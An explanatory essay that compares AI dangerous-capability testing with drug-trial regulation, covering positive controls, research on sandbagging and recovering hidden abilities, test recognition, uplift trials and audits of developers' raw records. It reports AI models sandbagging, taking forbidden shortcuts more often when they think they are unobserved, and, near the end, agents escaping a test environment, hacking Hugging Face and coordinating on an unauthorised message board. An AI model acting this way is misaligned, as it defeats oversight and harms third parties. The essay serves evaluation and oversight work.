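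Testers need a positive control, a model already known to be dangerous, to find out how often a test catches dangerous models. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. In nine public documents about leading models, only one result gave both the number of harmful outputs and the number of trials.

### When all the attempts fail together

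The rule of three and Kaur's calculation both assume that the trials are independent. Test questions often aren't, because developers write many versions of the same question. Suppose the 520 prompts consist of groups of 25 similar ones, with a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group. A standard correction divides 520 by 1 + 24 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from about 0.6% to about 2%, though this correction is only approximate.

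When an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, the results depend more strongly on one another. Kaur would count a hundred such prompts as one trial, and a different expert would have to start afresh for a second.

The worst case is a fault that affects every attempt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would fail every attempt because a tool is broken or the model is hiding its ability. A dangerous model would then produce a clean result at least 20% of the time, however many attempts the testers made. A checker who initially thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous could never lower that estimate below about 17%.

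Drug trials can have shared faults too, such as a badly set ECG machine, and the positive control helps reveal them. AI testers need positive controls for the same reason.

### Positive controls for AI tests

The simplest positive control is a task that testers already know the model can do. Before the main hacking test of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, testers could ask it to exploit an old, well-documented flaw. They would use the same scaffold, time limit and scoring as the main test. If Heron failed, they would look for a fault in the setup.

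As in the QT study, the control has to be close to the threshold being tested. If that threshold is breaking into a well-defended company network, success at a beginner's exercise does little to show that the test could have detected the capability. Testers can also run an older model whose usual score they know. If it scores unusually low, the test may be faulty, just as a drug trial may be when an established drug does worse than usual.

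Known tasks can't rule out sandbagging, because a model could do the control task normally and hold back on the dangerous one. To check for this, researchers build models with a hidden ability. In the most common method, they train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure the model's true ability, then see how much of it testers can recover without the password. If a model scores 90% with the password and 30% without it, testers who raise the score from 30% to 84% have recovered 54 of the 60 missing points, or 90% of the gap.

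### Experiments on recovering hidden abilities

The most realistic experiment so far was a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team trained five models. Two hid an ability, and the other three were harmless but could have odd habits to distract the testers. A second team had to identify which models were hiding an ability.

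The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that hid an ability and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

The training worked much better at recovering the ability. A single correct demonstration of a test task restored both models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it harder to tell which models had been hiding an ability. This matters less in a test for dangerous capabilities, where the main aim is to find out what the model can do. The developer can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

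Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than a password lock. Two successes out of two are also weak evidence, because they are consistent, at the 95% level, with a method that fails as often as 78% of the time. Training on tasks where the models weren't holding back didn't help, so testers need a correct demonstration of a task where the model is holding back. An expert can write one for a virology question, but perhaps not for a task that no person has completed.

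Researchers have also tried to recover hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's activity when it answers honestly and when it hides what it knows, then set part of that activity to its honest value while the model works. On eleven password-locked models, this closed 94 to 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. Adding random noise to the models, an earlier proposal, failed on all eleven.

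The method was less reliable on models that other researchers had locked. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two but only 44% on a third, and it failed on models with a different kind of lock. It also needs a few examples of the same model answering honestly. Researchers who know the password can get these easily, but testers who suspect a new model of sandbagging may not know when it is being honest. Le and colleagues also found that what they learned from one way of inducing sandbagging didn't carry over to others, so success on practice models doesn't guarantee success on a real one.

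In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off small components whose connections weakened when a model was underperforming. In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the components, this recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off randomly chosen components did on average. Accuracy on honest answers fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. Adding this information to existing methods, including further training, also improved them, which suggests that those methods had left some ability hidden.

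Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones, to estimate the worst that a model could do. If the model never tries a good answer, training has nothing to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to hold back in this way. They found that reinforcement learning could not recover the ability of models that had strongly learned to hold back, but training on correct examples restored it quickly.

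These experiments suggest that training on correct examples is the best method available, although nobody has shown that it works on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The method also requires deep access and time, which external evaluators often lack. Charnock and colleagues report that two such evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

A regulator would also have to decide how many positive controls to require. If Heron's testers recovered the hidden ability in all ten practice models, the true rate of missed abilities could still be as high as 26%. If they recovered it in all 30 of 30, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. The practice models would also need different kinds of lock, because testing thirty copies of one lock would be closer to one trial than to thirty.

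### When the model recognizes the test

Drug trials use blinding to keep people's hopes from affecting the results. AI tests can use part of this method, because the people who score a hacking test don't need to know whether a transcript came from Heron or from a practice model.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. The test reaches the model as text, and details such as an unlikely story or a tidy set of files may reveal that the situation isn't real. Blinding the scorers doesn't prevent this.

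In November 2026, Anthropic reported signs of test recognition in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the model's awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice.

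The audit tested Mythos 5.2's behaviour, not its dangerous capabilities, and a model that recognizes a test might simply behave more carefully. The figures therefore don't mean that the model sandbagged in 43% of its tests. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how much recognizing a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such a change directly, using a single task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The experiment also measured honesty, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would hide a dangerous skill.

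When models recognize tests, developers have responded in several ways, including discarding the results. Anthropic decided not to report full results from a set of tests for blackmail and other extreme behaviour because Claude Haiku 4.5 often said that it recognized them (quoted in Willison, 2025). That decision is honest, but it leaves a gap in the evidence.

Developers can also look for a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers measuring this awareness and suppressing the internal activity that represents it. If suppressing that activity raised a model's score on a dangerous task, the original score was probably too low. If the score stayed the same, researchers would still need to show that the suppression had worked.

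An easier check is to run the same dangerous task with and without a line in the prompt identifying it as a test. A lower score with the line would be a clear warning. Equal scores would be less informative, since the model may have recognized the test both times.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but it may have missed it. The testers in Taylor's contest missed a model that was hiding an ability, even though they were looking for one. Anthropic could make its finding more convincing by running the same monitoring on a few models with hidden abilities and reporting how many it caught.

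### A standard for null results

A regulator could adapt the QT study to a test of Heron's hacking ability:

| QT study | Test of Heron |
|---|---|
| Regulators worry about an effect of about 5 ms | The capability threshold names the kind of network that Heron must not be able to break into |
| The control drug's effect is near 5 ms | The practice models' hidden skill is near the threshold |
| Volunteers take more than the normal dose | Heron gets more time, better tools and more hints than an attacker is likely to provide |
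| The people reading the tracings don't know who took which drug | The scorers don't know which model produced each transcript |
| The upper bound on the effect is below 10 ms | The upper bound on the success rate is below a limit set in advance |

The demand for a positive control transfers well from drug approval to AI. A regulator could apply it now by refusing to count a null result that lacks a positive control, and would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The developer would have to pay for practice models and keep them secure, since a model with a real hidden hacking skill is dangerous in itself. For biological weapons, the developer could use a harmless scientific skill of similar difficulty, although testers might find it easier to recover than the dangerous one.

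Extra time and hints are useful, but they can't replace the positive control, because a model that is holding back may fail even with them. In a QT study, a high dose can sometimes replace the positive control, because a drug with a harmful effect will usually show more of it at twice the dose.

The upper bound transfers only in part, because it holds only for independent attempts at the tested tasks, with the tested tools, by a model that behaves as it would in real use. If Heron detects the test, or if attackers have a better scaffold, Heron's real success rate could be far above the bound.

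When a drug company has neither a positive control nor reassuring laboratory data, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect on the QT interval. But if the upper bound on the estimated effect is below 10 milliseconds, the agency accepts that an effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely. An AI developer without a positive control could make a similarly limited claim, such as that Heron failed 300 attempts with a particular set of tools, but it shouldn't conclude that Heron can't hack.

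## Randomized trials of whether a model helps people do harm

The tests described so far mostly measure what a model can do by itself, but some capability thresholds depend on how much a model helps people. Anthropic's CB-1, for example, depends on whether a model can significantly help someone who has basic technical training. A model can answer expert questions well and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

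An uplift trial, the AI test most like a drug trial, directly tests whether a model helps people do harm. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how many in each group succeed.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Active Site, an American research organization, ran the trial in the summer of 2025.

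The participants should resemble the people the developer is worried about. Real attackers don't volunteer, so Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to use AI and 76 to use only the ordinary internet. The statistician used a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check the assignment.

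The internet group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but filters on the devices and the network blocked AI tools. The AI group could use the same websites and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

Researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they need a harmless task that requires similar skills. Active Site set five laboratory tasks with safe materials. It told participants the goal of each task but gave them no instructions. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on the tasks.

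The primary endpoint was completing three core tasks. Active Site registered it before the trial began, and fixed the analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which group. The main analysis included everyone, even the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers lowered the passing mark for one task after the sessions ended, because the materials they supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They disclosed this change and made it before unblinding, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

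Participants knew whether they had access to AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the people scoring their work did not. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the scoring shuffled the samples from both groups.

To choose the number of participants, the researchers estimated that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

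### What the trial found

Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers expected. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. The largest gap among the core tasks was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. However, this comparison excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

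Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the control group completed the step. After seeing the results, they combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

The researchers conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but gave a modest benefit. They don't conclude that the models were safe. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. The researchers also warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst AI could do.

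### What "no significant difference" means here

The primary result is too imprecise to support even the statement that AI did not substantially increase completion. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the confidence interval is consistent with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% in the AI group. AI might have greatly reduced the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

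In Active Site's trial, the AI group had a slightly lower success rate than the internet group. The trial would still have failed the FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs, because its upper limit was 2.62 and the rule required one below 1.8.

A larger trial could pass, but it would need many participants if few of them succeed. If 6% of people succeed in both groups, researchers need about 950 people per group for a 90% chance of keeping the upper limit below 1.8, compared with about 90 per group if 40% succeed. An easier stand-in task therefore gives a much more precise answer with the same number of people, although it may be less like the dangerous work.

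A regulator would also have to choose the limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site's result rules out a fivefold increase for the novices and models in its trial, but a regulator would probably want to rule out much smaller effects too.

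The trial also lacked a positive control. Researchers could add one by having a third group work with an experienced human tutor. If that group also rarely finished, the tasks would be too hard, or the time too short, to show whether any kind of help works.

### A trial run by the developer

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons. Twelve used Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Each had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure already described in the scientific literature. Graders counted how many of 18 critical errors each plan contained. Any one of these errors would make the procedure fail.

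The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and did significantly better than the internet group. Nobody produced a complete plan. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

That benchmark uses only the score of the group with the model. A model could halve errors and still miss the benchmark, even though an uplift trial is meant to measure that improvement. Comparisons with earlier models are also unreliable. People using Claude Opus 4.5 in a previous trial made fewer errors than those using the newer Opus 4.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later group had three.

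| | Active Site | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 28 trained biologists |
| Work | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | A written plan in 16 hours |
| Models | Several companies' models from mid-2025 | An early version of the developer's newest model, and an older model |
| Assignment to groups | Random, by an independent statistician | Not described |
| Scoring | By people who didn't know the group | By a fixed rubric; blinding not described |
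| Plan | Public registration | Benchmark reported with the results |

Active Site's trial is much easier to check, and its analysis code is public. But it wasn't fully independent of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, helped pay for it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. A trial of models without their usual filters would also be hard to run without the developers' help.

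Anthropic's trial had the advantage of testing a new model on people closer to the experts CB-2 concerns. With little extra effort, the company could have made it more convincing by assigning people at random, hiding their groups from the graders and reporting that it had done so. Outside grading is also practical. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the consultancy Deloitte graded an earlier Anthropic trial, the only human uplift trial that any of seven leading developers had reported by July 2025.

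### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but AI models can be superseded before the results are published. Active Site's AI group received two new models during its eight-week trial, and the results came out six months after the last session. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial with the same problem. The trial tested 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Before the paper came out in May, Anthropic had reported on Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any model in the trial.

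An old trial that found a model helped people do harm can still be useful, because the developer should assume that a more capable successor also helps unless there is evidence otherwise. But if the trial found no effect, the developer can't assume the same of the successor.

Results for novices may not apply to experts either. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognize wrong answers. Aguirre and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite in hacking. On the easiest series of tasks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Their estimates were generally not statistically significant, so the question is still open. The group MCNAIR points out why it matters in a review of the Mythos 5.1 tests: Anthropic already treats several models as able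 to help people with basic training and now concentrates on what they can do for experts.

Unlike taking a pill, getting good answers from a model is a skill people have to learn. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. One of the 16 researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expected that a complete beginner might fail today but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. A trial can therefore underestimate the danger even if the model never changes.

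Safeguards can also hide a model's effect. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the result may understate how much AI could help an attacker who can get past the refusals.

These trials are also limited because they use a harmless task as a stand-in for a harmful one. Drug companies use stand-ins too, such as blood pressure, but researchers can later count strokes to check whether the stand-in was a good one. Nobody can run the corresponding trial for a biological weapon. Any single task also covers only one way of doing harm, and a model that doesn't help with that one may help with another.

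Keeping the control group away from the treatment is harder than in most drug trials, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but in a longer trial with less supervision, such use could make the groups look more alike than they should.

Finally, an uplift trial is harder to repeat on a new model than a benchmark, because it needs new participants. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of laboratory time, and few developers would repeat that for every release.

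### Remedies from the 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 guidelines from medicine, economics and other fields and adapts them to AI. Several address the problems above:

- Fix the exact model version for the whole trial.
- Measure people's skill with AI before assigning them, and balance the groups on it.
- Record how much each person actually uses AI, including people in the control group.
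- Give both groups the same interface apart from the AI.
- Hide the groups from the graders, and check that different graders give similar scores.
- Name the company's funding and other support, including free access to its models.

The paper also offers a template for reporting results. Researchers state who took part, what the task was, which AI participants could use, what the comparison was and how long the trial lasted, then give the effect with its confidence interval. Applying the result to other people or newer models requires further evidence. Under this template, Active Site's result would apply to novices doing particular laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models over eight weeks. Stating those limits would discourage the broader claim that AI can't help people make weapons.

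Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could guarantee access to a fixed version of a model until a trial ends. They also suggest that those running the trial could offer an amnesty afterwards, so that people in the control group can admit to using AI without a penalty.

One guideline is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities because it makes real effects easier to miss. It calls for a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before researchers claim a new effect of AI. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect, so the stricter threshold reduces false alarms. But under the assumptions Active Site used to plan its trial, it would also have reduced the chance of detecting the expected benefit from 90% to about 63%. When the concern is a dangerous model, a regulator should instead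 rely on the guidelines' recommendation to use equivalence testing for claims of little or no effect. This would work much like the FDA's diabetes rule.

The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials. But most are standard practice in medicine, and several cost little compared with recruiting participants.

### When a trial is worth its cost

An uplift trial is most useful when the hard part of a dangerous task is something a person has to do by hand. No written test would have revealed that Active Site's novices often struggled with models that did very well on written biology questions, or that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

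For tasks done at a computer, testing the model alone is usually faster than running a trial and may reveal more. The models in Zhang's study often outperformed the novices using them. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virology plan alone with extra tools, it averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists who used it. A developer can run such tests after every major update, but a trial that lasts months can't be repeated that often.

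Large trials can show whether quick benchmark tests are reliable, just as earlier trials linking blood pressure to strokes let drug companies rely on blood pressure readings. Researchers could occasionally run a large trial with an older and a newer model to see whether the one with the better benchmark score also gives people more help. If it did in several trials, developers would have better reason to rely on benchmarks between trials. The link is weak at present, so developers should respond to a high benchmark score with safeguards, without waiting for a trial.

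A large trial makes the most sense before the release of an open-weight model, because people can keep using the same weights for years. It makes less sense when the developer has already adopted the safeguards that a bad result would require. Small trials can still show where people get stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that was too small to give a statistically significant result, but the researchers still identified several points where controls might limit misuse. However, a developer shouldn't present a trial with a dozen people as evidence that its model gives no dangerous help.

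## Checking raw data and inspecting the places where tests were run

A developer can choose a sensitive test, follow its plan and still report the results wrongly. It might leave out some attempts, score others incorrectly or invent them. A system card gives mostly totals and averages, which don't show whether the records behind them are sound. Drug regulators have the same problem with sponsors, so they ask for the underlying data and visit some of the places it came from.

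### From a patient's chart to the FDA

Suppose a nurse in a trial of the blood pressure pill measures a patient's pressure as 148 and writes it in the chart. Someone at the clinic copies the number into the trial's forms, the sponsor adds it to a database, and the sponsor's statisticians average thousands of such numbers. Mistakes or fraud can occur at any step.

The FDA's statisticians check the sponsor's calculation. The sponsor submits each patient's data along with its own summary, so the statisticians can repeat the calculation and try others. If the sponsor reports that a pill lowers blood pressure by 5 points more than a placebo, the statisticians might find that it left out patients who stopped taking the pill, and that including them reduces the benefit to 3 points.

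Inspectors go to some of the hospitals and clinics and compare the patients' charts with the submitted data, because reanalysis can't show whether the numbers in the database are true. If a chart has 148 where the database has 138, they ask why. They also check whether the doctors followed the protocol. According to the GAO, the FDA aims to plan its review, including which sites to inspect, within 45 days of receiving an application, and it chooses sites by risk. The statisticians can help choose, for example by pointing out a clinic where the readings vary less than real ones do.

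Inspectors caught a fraud this way in 2002, when the FDA was reviewing a 24,000-patient safety study of the antibiotic Ketek. They visited the Alabama doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and found signs that she had falsified records. She later received a prison sentence of nearly five years. Inspectors found problems at other busy sites too, and the FDA stopped relying on the study. It still approved Ketek in 2004, based on other trials and on reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. In 2007, after cases of severe liver damage, the agency withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses.

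### How many sites inspectors reach

The inspector general of the US health department found in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites from 2000 to 2005 (HHS OIG, *OIG Releases Report of FDA's Oversight of Clinical Trials*). Three-quarters of those inspections were of a type that usually takes place after a trial has ended and often focuses on data quality. The FDA also had no complete list of ongoing trials.

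Inspectors visit a larger share of sites in the most important trials, but the share is still low. Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (2022) summarizes a *BMJ* investigation that covered trials of COVID-19 products. Inspectors visited 9 of the 153 sites in Pfizer's vaccine trial before the FDA licensed the vaccine. They visited 10 of 99 sites for Moderna's vaccine and 5 of 73 for the antiviral drug remdesivir.

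Suppose 2 of a trial's 100 sites have falsified their data and inspectors choose 5 sites at random. The chance that they miss both bad sites is (95 × 94) ÷ (100 × 99), or about 90%, so they have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Visiting 20 sites would raise that chance to about 36%, and they would have to visit about 68 to raise it to 90%.

Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing sites well, as they did with Ketek, and by following up on complaints. Brook Jackson, a regional director who had worked on the Pfizer trial, told the FDA about falsified data, unblinded patients and poorly trained staff at three sites. A random choice of 9 of the 153 sites would include at least one of those three only about 17% of the time. Jackson had identified the sites for the FDA, but it inspected none of them.

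The GAO found that the FDA classed only 3% of its clinical research inspections from 2012 to 2020 as having found deficiencies serious enough for regulatory action. Most sites may be honest and careful, but inspectors told the GAO they were frustrated that problems they had found, such as failures to follow the protocol, didn't lead to more serious classifications. The rules for a common type of study behind generic drugs also don't require researchers to follow the protocol or keep certain records, which limits the FDA's ability to cite serious deficiencies.

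Staffing is part of the problem. The FDA had 89 inspectors for this work in 2022 and about 100 when the GAO reported in 2024. A new inspector can take up to a year to be ready to inspect alone. Inspections peaked in 2017 and had not recovered by early 2023. David Gortler, a former adviser to the head of the FDA, disputes that money is the obstacle. He told the *BMJ* that the agency could have hired retired staff or contractors.

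Thin coverage like this can be acceptable in drug trials partly because each site contributes little to the result. Suppose the blood pressure pill has a true benefit of 5 points and one site in 100 invents data showing a benefit of 30. The trial's average benefit rises by only a quarter of a point. The possibility of a visit may also deter some fraud. An AI developer usually runs a test in one place, so an error there can affect the entire result, but inspecting that place covers the entire test.

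### The records behind an AI test

AI tests leave records similar to those of a drug trial:

| Drug trial | AI test | What a checker might find |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each patient | Score for each attempt | Totals that don't match the report |
| Patients' charts | Full transcripts of the model's reasoning, actions and answers | A refusal or a broken tool that the developer counted as inability |
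| Records of patients who dropped out | Failed and discarded runs | High scores that the developer left out |
| Programs for the statistical analysis | Scoring code | Successes that the code marked as failures |
| Records of the doses given | Configuration, including prompts, tools and time limits | A weaker setup than the report describes |
| Retained pills | Stored checkpoint | A different model from the one the developer released |

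Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, reports 4 successes in 100 attempts at the final hacking test. With 95% confidence, this result rules out a true success rate above about 9%, so Heron stays below the 10% limit in its test plan.

A checker then reads the transcripts and finds that the scaffold crashed in 40 attempts before Heron did anything. Four successes in the other 60 attempts rule out only a rate above about 15%, which is no longer good enough. The checker also finds three break-ins that the scoring code missed because Heron saved the proof under an unexpected file name. That makes seven successes in 60 attempts, or about 12%, so the developer should treat Heron as capable of hacking. The developer may have made both mistakes honestly, but nobody could have found them from the reported score.

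Discarded runs need particular attention. A developer can have good reasons to discard a run, such as a power failure, but it can also discard one after seeing a high score. The checker therefore needs a list of every run started and the reason for each one the developer left out. In much the same way, drug companies account for every patient they enroll.

### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators don't usually see all these records. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, which differ in what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have:

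| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they see of the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read the answers and reasoning, and use versions with fewer safeguards | Statements about the results and methods | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also train it on their own data and see how likely it considers each possible word | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
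| 3 | Also examine and change its internal activity | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

At the first level, an evaluator may have to accept the developer's word about its own results. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Only the third level includes the transcripts of the developer's tests, and Charnock and colleagues describe that level as experimental. Drug applications routinely include the equivalent data for each patient.

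A regulator can ask for transcripts before the third level becomes normal. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer can offer more access in one respect than in another, and reading old transcripts doesn't require access to a model's weights. Some transcripts are dangerous because they discuss particular pathogens or ways around a safeguard. For these, the researchers suggest removing sensitive details that don't affect the results, or showing the transcripts only to evaluators with strong security.

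External evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most external tests, but two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. The FDA aims to review a standard drug application in ten months, including any inspections.

That comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because a drug application contains years of studies and an AI evaluator can run many tests in a day. But a week is usually too short to design a new test, build a scaffold for the new model or repeat a test that went wrong, so evaluators can do little more than run the tests they already have. If they are given longer, the developer may keep changing the model while they study an older version. Developers could save time by sending the test plan, the scoring code and the records of earlier checkpoints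 before the final model is ready.

### What METR saw in 2026, and what it could publish

METR's access to developers' records grew during 2026. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw more than the public did, but it still depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down.

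A pilot project in February and March went further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning, and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on their own without permission on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. METR assessed each company as a whole and hopes to repeat the exercise periodically, so its timing doesn't depend on releases. This suits AI better than reviewing each product once, as with drugs, because developers use new models internally before releasing them.

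The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. If companies with worrying results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is, much as leaving antidepressant trials unpublished made those drugs look better.

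METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor particularly relevant. One reader commented under the summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people received company equipment and a place to work, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people who make decisions about it, whereas a drug inspector usually arrives after the trial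 is over and has to reconstruct what happened. But an evaluator who works beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as they do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

Two METR reports from November suggest that deeper access can change a checker's conclusions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the August report and extensive other data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the nearest AI equivalent to an FDA statistician analyzing a sponsor's data and reaching a different answer from the sponsor.

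Readers can't check METR's reasoning in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than omitting evidence without saying so, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

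The FDA also keeps some of its findings from the public. For instance, it doesn't usually tell a journal when inspectors find serious problems in a trial the journal has published. But the FDA can use data the public never sees to refuse to approve a drug. METR has no such power, so what it can publish matters more.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

METR's most detailed account of raw records came from an inquiry into a security incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board they had created without permission.

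OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The two sides agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 to July 13. These dates excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and later break-ins into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

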